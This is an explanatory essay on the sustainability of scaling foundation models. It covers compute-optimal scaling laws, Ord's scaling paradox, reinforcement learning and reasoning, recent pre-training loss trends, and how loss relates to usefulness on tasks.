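# Is scaling up foundation models sustainable, and what are the alternatives?

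## What does it mean to scale up a foundation model?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but others work with images, speech or protein sequences. Scaling up a foundation model means using more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more data and more computing power. This has been the leading way to improve these models since about 2018. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

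Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They had considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it didn't convey that these models are unfinished. A foundation model is a base on which other people build, and any flaw in the base passes to whatever they build. The opposite is a domain-specific model, which developers build or train mainly for one field or kind of data. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, distinguishes the two by the breadth of their training data and the range of tasks they can do. A large scrape of the web counts as broad data, unlike a set of weather records. A model that only generates music has a narrow range of uses.

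### How developers make one

Today's foundation models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a parameter, or weight, and a model's size is its number of parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

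The first and broadest stage is pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the ones before it. Loss measures how badly it predicts. The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can use trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much good at doing what a user asks.

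Developers then train the base model further. In fine-tuning they use a smaller, chosen dataset, say a large set of radiological images for a model that will work in hospitals. In reinforcement learning the model produces attempts and the training procedure rewards the good ones. The rewards may come from human raters or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Much of this work aims at alignment, meaning how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, and here it can outweigh size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had gone through training on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. (What raters prefer is one measure among several. The small model did not thereby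 know as much as the large one.)

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, illustrates the whole sequence. DeepSeek pre-trained the larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. It then used fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning to make separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and other areas. Finally, it trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. This last step is a form of distillation, which developers more often use to train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DeepSeek also put the parameters online for anyone to download. V4 is therefore called open-weight, a term that applies to models of any size.

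After training a model, developers add software such as a chat window, web search and filters for harmful requests, and people send it questions. Answering each question takes computation, as training does.

### Parameters, data and compute

When people call one model larger than another, they may mean that it has more parameters, more training data, more training compute or more inference compute. Training compute is the total arithmetic done in training, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications). Inference compute is the arithmetic done each time a trained model answers.

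These quantities are connected. For a standard language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more data.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) departed from the usual approach by using the compute budget of an existing model, Gopher, to train a model a quarter of the size, called Chinchilla.

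| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute | about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | about the same |
| Inference compute per token | | roughly a quarter of Gopher's |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Whether this was scaling up or scaling down depends on the measure. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, but it was trained on almost five times as much data. It used the same amount of training compute and needed less compute to produce each answer.

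Even the parameter count has since become ambiguous. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers consist of many parallel blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only about 49 billion are active for any one token, and compute depends on the active number. V4-Pro is therefore more than twenty times as large as Chinchilla by total parameters but somewhat smaller by active ones. Applying the rule above to the active parameters gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, roughly seventeen times Chinchilla's. This estimate is rough because the rule ignores parts of the design, but all of the increase comes from extra data.

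Inference compute can grow while the other three quantities stay fixed. Usually this happens because a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers call models trained to do this reasoning models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube". A reasoning model compared pencils, candles and coffee beans with each line and arrived at the coffee bean. Writing out the steps takes more computation per question, but it can partly make up for a model's smaller size. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller model of the pair comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it is allowed more of these steps, but still trails it on factual knowledge.

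### How scale became the leading strategy

Three critics of scaling up, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, trace the strategy to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 (*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, 2024). AlexNet had 60 million parameters and ran on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips first developed for video games. It won that year's ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Its creators wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

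Datasets were harder to enlarge. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) reports that the competition's training set had 1.2 million labeled images, and labels cost money. Pre-training on raw text removed that limit. The transformer, a 2017 network design that makes good use of many processors in parallel, let developers use this new supply of data.

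In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known defence of the strategy, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, nearly the only way to do better would be to build in what people already know about the field, such as chess strategy or how the vocal tract works. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but progress then levels off, because the built-in knowledge complicates the method and makes it worse at using the much greater computing power that has since become available. The breakthrough comes from researchers who rely instead on search (trying out very many possibilities) or on learning.

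Sutton's examples are computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Search had similar success in Go about twenty years later, with the help of programs that learned by playing themselves. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building their own discoveries into systems and build in only the general methods by which a system can make discoveries.

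This argument generalizes from a handful of prominent cases. It concerns which kind of method wins as computation gets cheaper, not whether a company should train a bigger language model next year. Language models also fit his conclusion awkwardly, since they absorb an enormous amount of written human knowledge.

Varoquaux and colleagues also object that the growth has come from people spending more, and much less from falling prices. Current figures support this. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable general models at a given date) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computation therefore accounts for a factor of only about 1.4 a year. Sutton may still be right about methods, but his argument assumes that extra computation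 becomes available on its own, and most of it has had to be paid for.

OpenAI took the bet on scale furthest. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. GPT-3 could also attempt a new task from a plain description. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody had specifically trained it to do this or anticipated that it could. In the same year, researchers published a scaling law for language models, a fitted formula that relates loss to parameters, data or compute, and developers took it as grounds to expect that the next increase in scale would help too. GPT-4 followed in 2023. It was OpenAI's first model with an undisclosed parameter count, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts the count at 1.8 trillion.

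Model sizes then fell. Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o, a successor from 2024, had around 200 billion parameters, though he thought this could easily be off by a factor of two. He attributes the fall mainly to demand, because when a great many people use a model, answering them becomes a large expense relative to training, and training a smaller model on more data saves money overall. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for instance, has the same number of parameters as Llama 2 70B but took more compute to train.

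Training compute rose about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation until GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI focused on the stages after pre-training, where new techniques for teaching models to reason gave more improvement per dollar. However, OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that experiments took up most of the company's compute in 2024, more than final training runs or answering customers' questions. Whether growth stopped with GPT-5 may therefore depend on whether one measures the final training run or all research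 and development compute. Epoch AI considered the dip in training compute temporary and expected GPT-6 to need more than GPT-4.5.

### Sustainable in what sense?

The word "sustainable" is about as loose as the word "larger". A person who asks whether scaling is sustainable may want to know any of the following:

- Can the inputs keep up, and can anyone pay for them? At fivefold a year, training compute grows about 3,000-fold in five years, and chips, electricity, data and money would have to follow, less whatever engineers save through efficiency.
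- Is the environmental cost acceptable, including to people who get nothing out of the models?
- Do the gains justify the cost? The worry here is diminishing returns, where each further unit of resources brings a smaller gain than the one before.
- Does the growth serve society, or mainly the companies that can afford it?

Scaling can be sustainable in one respect but not in another. A rich company may be able to pay for a training run whose emissions are too high, and a run that is affordable, clean and profitable may do nothing for patients or schoolchildren. Varoquaux and colleagues call the trajectory of scaling economically and environmentally unsustainable, and say it also causes harm by neglecting fields such as health and education and concentrating power in a few firms.

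Proponents of scaling argue that more compute and data have consistently improved performance. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow calculates that even GPT-4.5, which many found disappointing, was at or above the trend set by Meta's Llama 3 models. Others, including Varoquaux and colleagues, think scale is overvalued. They accept that it helps in some cases but object that it gets too much attention at the expense of other research. Others would scale in other ways, by putting additional compute into reinforcement learning or into longer reasoning when the model is used. Bengio and colleagues find that recent improvements have increasingly come from these methods. Some would keep AI narrow for safety, arguing that a system built for one field is easier to control than one that can do almost anything. This approach requires a workable line between narrow and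 general models, and *Frontier AI Regulation* reviews the possible ways to draw one and finds none fully satisfying.

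## How much does accuracy improve when compute grows?

More training compute makes a language model better at predicting text, and researchers can estimate in advance roughly how much better. The usual measure is loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. It would be 0.69 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half, and zero for a model that always gave it a probability of one.

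### The scaling laws

The first widely used formulas came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The losses fitted three simple equations:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

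Here $L$ is the loss on text the model hasn't seen, $N$ is the number of parameters (excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions), $D$ is the number of tokens in the dataset and $C$ is the training compute. Each equation applies when nothing else limits the model's performance. The third also assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget. The fitted constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ depend on details such as how the tokenizer splits text, and they matter less than the exponents.

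These are power laws, so each time the input grows by a given factor, the loss falls by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, a cut of 5%. Increasing compute tenfold cuts the loss by about 11%, and cutting the remaining loss by another 11% takes another tenfold increase.

The compute law held across eight orders of magnitude, and the design of the network hardly mattered by comparison. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, loss changed only slightly. They saw no sign of the trend breaking, but pointed out that it must flatten eventually because loss can't reach zero. Many words can follow "I really like", so no model could always predict the next one.

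Hoffmann and colleagues put this limit into the formula itself. They trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite data. Together they make up the reducible loss. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and the published values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

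Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team advised making the model about 5.4 times larger and using 1.9 times the data, while Hoffmann's team advised multiplying both by about 3.2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the disagreement to Kaplan's 2020 study relying on the early part of training runs, before the loss had settled, which made large, briefly trained models look better than they were. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter then became the rule of thumb, compared with only one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher.

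The published constants were wrong, though. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data behind them and refitted the formula. The program Hoffmann's team used to find the best constants had stopped too early, and their paper had also rounded the results. The new values were $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$.

At Chinchilla's compute budget, the published constants predict the lowest loss for a model with about 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, which is less than half Chinchilla's size. The corrected constants give about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla. The correction therefore brought the formula into line with the Hoffmann team's own advice to scale $N$ and $D$ equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found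 that this advice holds up.

### What a hundredfold increase buys

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying both numbers by ten would raise training compute a hundredfold, to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because compute scales with their product.

With the 2022 constants, the model-size penalty starts at 0.083. Ten times the parameters divides it by $10^{0.34}$, or about 2.2, which leaves 0.038. The data penalty starts at 0.163, and ten times the tokens divides it by $10^{0.28}$, or about 1.9, which leaves 0.086. The reducible loss therefore goes from 0.247 to 0.124. The same calculation with the 2024 constants gives a similar answer:

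| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Reducible loss before | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible loss after | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Total loss before | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Total loss after | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Fall in reducible loss | 50% | 56% |
| Fall in total loss | 6% | 4% |

Using a hundred times the compute lowers the loss by about a twentieth, which is half of the error that any model could remove. Scaling looks better when described by the second figure. That figure also seems fairer, because nobody should blame a model for failing to predict the unpredictable. But it depends on the irreducible loss, which researchers only estimate by extrapolating from models they have trained. The two estimates here differ by 0.127, slightly more than the whole reduction in loss from the hundredfold increase under either set of constants.

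### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the case for being unimpressed in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the exponent of 0.050 from the 2020 study, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy:

$$C = k \, a^{20}$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $k$ is a constant. Doubling the accuracy takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, which is about a million. The original chart bears this out, since the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ of the unit on its axis. The corresponding powers are 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists generally count a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely higher than 3.

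Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before. Both leaps in quality were easy to see, but in most areas of life one would expect 70 times the resources to make a visible difference. By the estimates he cites, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year while developers quadrupled the compute they used, so "effective compute" grew about twelvefold a year. However, he thinks the algorithms only lower the constant $k$ and do not change the exponent. He concludes that progress has been impressive per year but poor per unit of resource.

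The figure of a million comes from measuring the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Under the Chinchilla formula, halving the *reducible* loss takes between 50 and 90 times the compute, depending on the constants used. An irreducible loss would bend the loss curve away from a straight line on logarithmic axes even if the reducible part kept falling as predicted, so the bend in the Chinchilla results need not support Ord's view that they make matters worse, if anything. His broader point still holds, because halving the reducible loss twice takes thousands of times the compute.

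If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the reducible loss will halve about every two and a half years, not counting improvements in algorithms. If training costs keep growing at their current rate of 3.5-fold a year, each halving would cost 20 to 30 times as much as the last.

Ord gives several reasons why companies might still invest. When the scaling laws appeared, the largest training runs were small compared with what a big company could afford, so there was room to multiply the cost thousands of times. The possible payoff, replacing much of human labour or bringing scientific advances forward, could justify very large bills. Revenue might also rise much faster than accuracy does. If it rose faster than spending, each extra dollar would earn more than the one before, and we would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they could. Finally, a model might become good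 enough to find better algorithms itself. Any of these could make the spending rational, but none follows from a scaling law, which doesn't predict what people will pay for a lower loss.

Defenders of scaling can reply that returns to compute were already diminishing in 2020, when the paper published the exponents, and that developers went ahead knowing this. Under a power law with a small exponent, an expensive model improves only a little on the last one. A model that did worse than the curve would be evidence against scaling, but the blogger tmychow's calculation put even GPT-4.5 at or above the earlier trend. This is a good reply to people who took GPT-4.5 as proof that scaling had stopped working. It doesn't answer Ord, who accepts that the laws are smooth and long-lasting and calls them proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

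### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

When the next pre-training run would be expensive, a developer can spend the money on later stages of training instead. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the stages after pre-training offered more improvement per dollar. A smaller base model also makes reinforcement learning less expensive, since the model must attempt each problem many times and each attempt uses less compute on a smaller model.

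Two publications from late 2026 put numbers on the difference. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released loss figures for the company's pre-trained models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study with Sam McCandlish and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, answered him in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the results:

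| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Their losses are almost the same as GPT-4o's, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss that its larger pre-training run paid for, and it still scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and about 140 at nearly identical losses. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

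Pachocki agrees about the mechanism, noting that writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. The scaling laws from 2020 and 2022 therefore cover only pre-training. There is much less public evidence on whether reinforcement learning and inference compute bring better returns.

The available evidence again points to diminishing returns. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for very strong high-school students. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for inference. Ord reads the charts as showing that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by a constant factor. The compute required therefore grows exponentially with accuracy, which is worse in principle than growth that follows a power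 law.

Two years later, Microsoft AI (2026) reported "long, log-linear" improvement from reinforcement learning on its model MAI-Thinking-1. If this developer's account of its own method is right, accuracy has kept improving, but each equal gain still requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Such charts may not reflect a general law, because some of their shape comes from the exam. A percentage score can't rise in a straight line forever, and MAI-Thinking-1 already scores 97% on the 2025 AIME.

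In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared the slopes of the two o1 charts. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep as the one for inference, so a gain that takes 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. The early increases were affordable because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training compute, so multiplying it by ten hardly changed the total. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute several times over. Ord's estimate rests on a small number of published charts, and the ratio of slopes could easily differ for other tasks or better methods. The argument about the small starting share is more secure because it relies only on arithmetic.

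In another essay from the same year, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning has helped mainly by getting models to make good use of longer reasoning. That would change the economics, because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, while longer reasoning costs money each time a model answers.

### Is the pre-training curve still holding?

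GPT-5's smaller training run led some people to conclude that pre-training had reached its limit. OpenAI's figures are the best public evidence on this. They give the loss (also called log-perplexity) on a held-out sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, as the table shows, has reached 0.761, and 机器之心 reports 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, GPT-6.2 Astra 47% and the unreleased model 48%.

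The improvement has been very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning.

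Raschka takes the figures as confirmation that pre-training hasn't plateaued, which seems right. But he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, because OpenAI plotted loss against date. A scaling law relates loss to compute. Loss can fall over time because a company uses more compute or because better methods lower the loss at every level of compute, and OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much each contributed.

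Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the shift has been large. Its pre-training loss also fell faster in 2026, though it used different data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Yet according to McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so most of these Claude models took less than five times as much. Kaplan says that better algorithms have become the main source of growth in capability. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. This makes returns per unit of compute harder to judge, because a model's final training run may depend on a great deal of research compute that its FLOP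 count leaves out.

OpenAI attributes the 2026 jump mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems doing some of the work. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. If so, the steep rise reflects a company catching up and should not be extrapolated into 2027. The average gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra is about 0.04 a year, roughly double the earlier rate and a quarter of the later one.

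The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the figures are adjusted for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change may have hidden some progress in the flat years, though it explains the later fall less naturally. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because the held-out sample is small. The sample is also all code, and progress on other text may look different.

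The irreducible loss, the part no model can remove, is unknown here too, because nobody knows how predictable OpenAI's code is. If it were zero, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would remove 16% of the removable loss. If it were 0.6, the same step would remove about half. Pachocki expects the measured gains to shrink as models approach the limit, while each small gain corresponds to a larger increase in intelligence. He may be right, but a chart of loss alone would look the same if scaling were becoming less effective.

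## Do shrinking gains in accuracy mean shrinking gains in usefulness?

Shrinking gains in accuracy don't necessarily mean shrinking gains in usefulness, because most of the tokens that count towards a language model's loss matter little to a user. If a model gets better at predicting the commas in a contract, its loss falls but it is no better at law. It may become far more useful when it stops misreading one crucial clause, even though its loss hardly changes. Predicting how much scaling will help users therefore means inferring performance on actual tasks from loss, and that relation is much less regular than the one between compute and loss.

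### From loss to test scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores follow loss in a predictable way. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project, in which Gadre and colleagues had trained models on several bodies of text and tested them on everything from trivia to law-school admission questions. For each task they looked at whether the scores followed a curve of roughly this form:

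$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Here $y$ is the score, $x$ is the loss, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. If the curve is accurate, a developer can fit it to results from small, cheap models and predict an expensive model's score before training it.

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. Nine tasks showed no trend, and seven showed a very noisy one. On six tasks the score rose and fell, on four it got worse as the loss improved, and on two it jumped suddenly.

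Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend can depend on which text a researcher uses to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of text looked better than models trained on another when the loss was measured on web pages, but worse when it was measured on computer code. OpenAI's recent loss figures come entirely from its own code. Small changes to a test also affect the trend. Scores on Commonsense QA rose and fell in Gadre's project but improved smoothly in a second project, whose models were trained on some of the same text but whose setup differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

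The 39% figure is less certain than it looks. In *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, Robertson objects that Lourie and colleagues sorted the plots by eye and gave no numerical threshold for a good fit. He had OpenAI's o3 model sort the same 46 plots under prompts of varying strictness. It classified 3 tasks as predictable under the strictest prompt, and 23, 24 and 30 in the runs that applied the original paper's definition. An AI model is not an ideal judge, and two of those runs differed by six tasks even though they used the same prompt. But 16 of the 46 tasks were classified as unpredictable both in the original paper and under every prompt. It seems safe to conclude only that at least a third of the tasks were irregular.

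This finding is about forecasting, and it doesn't show that large models stop improving at the irregular tasks. The models in the second project had at most a billion parameters. Models too small to follow a law-school question will guess, so their scores show no trend, regardless of how larger models perform. Even when a developer can predict the loss quite well, it can't promise which tasks the next expensive run will improve.

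### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

Even when a score improves predictably, the value of the improvement depends on what is measured. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) imagine two software engineers who use the same AI coding agent. One checks the code every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be right. Her success rate can't exceed 100%, so she has less reason to pay for a larger model as models approach that limit. The other wants to hand over the longest job that the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. The length of a job has no upper limit, so she may keep benefiting from larger models indefinitely.

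Whether a developer with little money can catch up with a rich one depends on the same distinction. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer that triples its spending on training every year with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips (about 1.36 times more computation per dollar each year) and better algorithms (about 2.8 times). Effective compute therefore grows more than elevenfold a year for the first and nearly fourfold for the second. The gap in performance may stop widening even though the gap in compute keeps growing.

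Their first theorem covers any measure that has a ceiling and never falls as compute grows. On such a measure, the gap between the two developers shrinks to zero in the long run, because both scores approach the same limit as compute increases. The theorem applies to every test scored out of 100 and to loss. Members of the same group had already shown this for loss.

If a measure has no ceiling, the gap between the two developers closes when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and widens when it grows faster, provided that the growth is reasonably regular. When compute grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm grows in a straight line. The rich developer's line is steeper, so the logarithm of its compute settles at a constant multiple of the other's. Taking the logarithm again turns that multiple into a constant difference, so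 a measure that grows in step with log log C leaves a fixed gap forever. Squaring the compute, from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, raises log log C by only 0.7, and very few measures without a ceiling grow more slowly than that.

Whether more compute makes a chess program more useful depends on what the program is for. Its strength relative to a fixed opponent can keep rising with compute, so whoever spends more stays ahead on that measure. But its win rate against humans can't exceed 100%, and any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a person who only wants a program that can beat them gains nothing from a data centre.

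### A job with many steps

The second engineer's measure deserves a closer look, because it is closely related to the first engineer's. Take a job of $n$ steps, and suppose that the agent gets each step wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and that one mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing is

$$q = (1-e)^n$$

and the longest job that the agent can finish with probability $q$ is

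$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{e}$$

The length is inversely proportional to the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% has these effects:

| | 1% error per step | 0.5% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single step | 99% | 99.5% |
| Success on a 100-step job | 37% | 61% |
| Longest job at 50% success | 69 steps | 138 steps |
| Longest job at 99% success | 1 step | 2 steps |

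The new model's half-point gain on a test of single steps turns an agent that usually fails at a 100-step job into one that usually succeeds. It also doubles the length of job the agent can complete at any fixed success rate. On the single-step test alone, the gain is easy to dismiss as noise.

This is the best reason to doubt that small gains in accuracy are small gains in usefulness, but returns to compute still diminish. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute under the Chinchilla scaling law, so doubling the length of job a model can complete does too. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the figure Ord cites, jobs would get about 50% longer each year. Measured task lengths have grown several times faster than that. Most of the growth must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, presumably the reinforcement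 learning and longer reasoning that put o3 so far above GPT-4o at the same loss.

The model of independent steps is also too simple, and its predictions can be too low or too high. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes can finish much longer jobs than its error rate suggests, but it will still fail every job that requires knowledge it lacks, however short.

Fogelson and colleagues also ran their two developers forward on real measurements. They used the success rates and the seven-month doubling time from METR's first study of task length, and started both developers level at GPT-4 in March 2023. Their constants give the following results:

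| | Growing budget | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks, autumn 2026 | 83% | 49% |
| Success on one-hour tasks, spring 2033 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| Task length at 50% success, autumn 2026 | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Task length at 50% success, spring 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the gap peaks at about 34 points around now and falls below 3 points by 2033. Over the same years, the gap in task length grows from a factor of 6 to a factor of 200. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates and do not offer them as forecasts.

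The eventual success of the developer with the smaller budget also depends on better algorithms reaching everybody. If the leading companies keep their discoveries secret, it catches up more slowly. And where the best model takes the whole prize, as in a bid for a single contract, a ceiling on the score doesn't help the loser, because the richer developer can keep winning by a margin too small to matter to anyone else.

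### What the trend lines measure

The two best-known measures of general progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons, have no ceiling. The index adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark, so it can keep rising after models reach the top score on any one test. As of November 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian outlet iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

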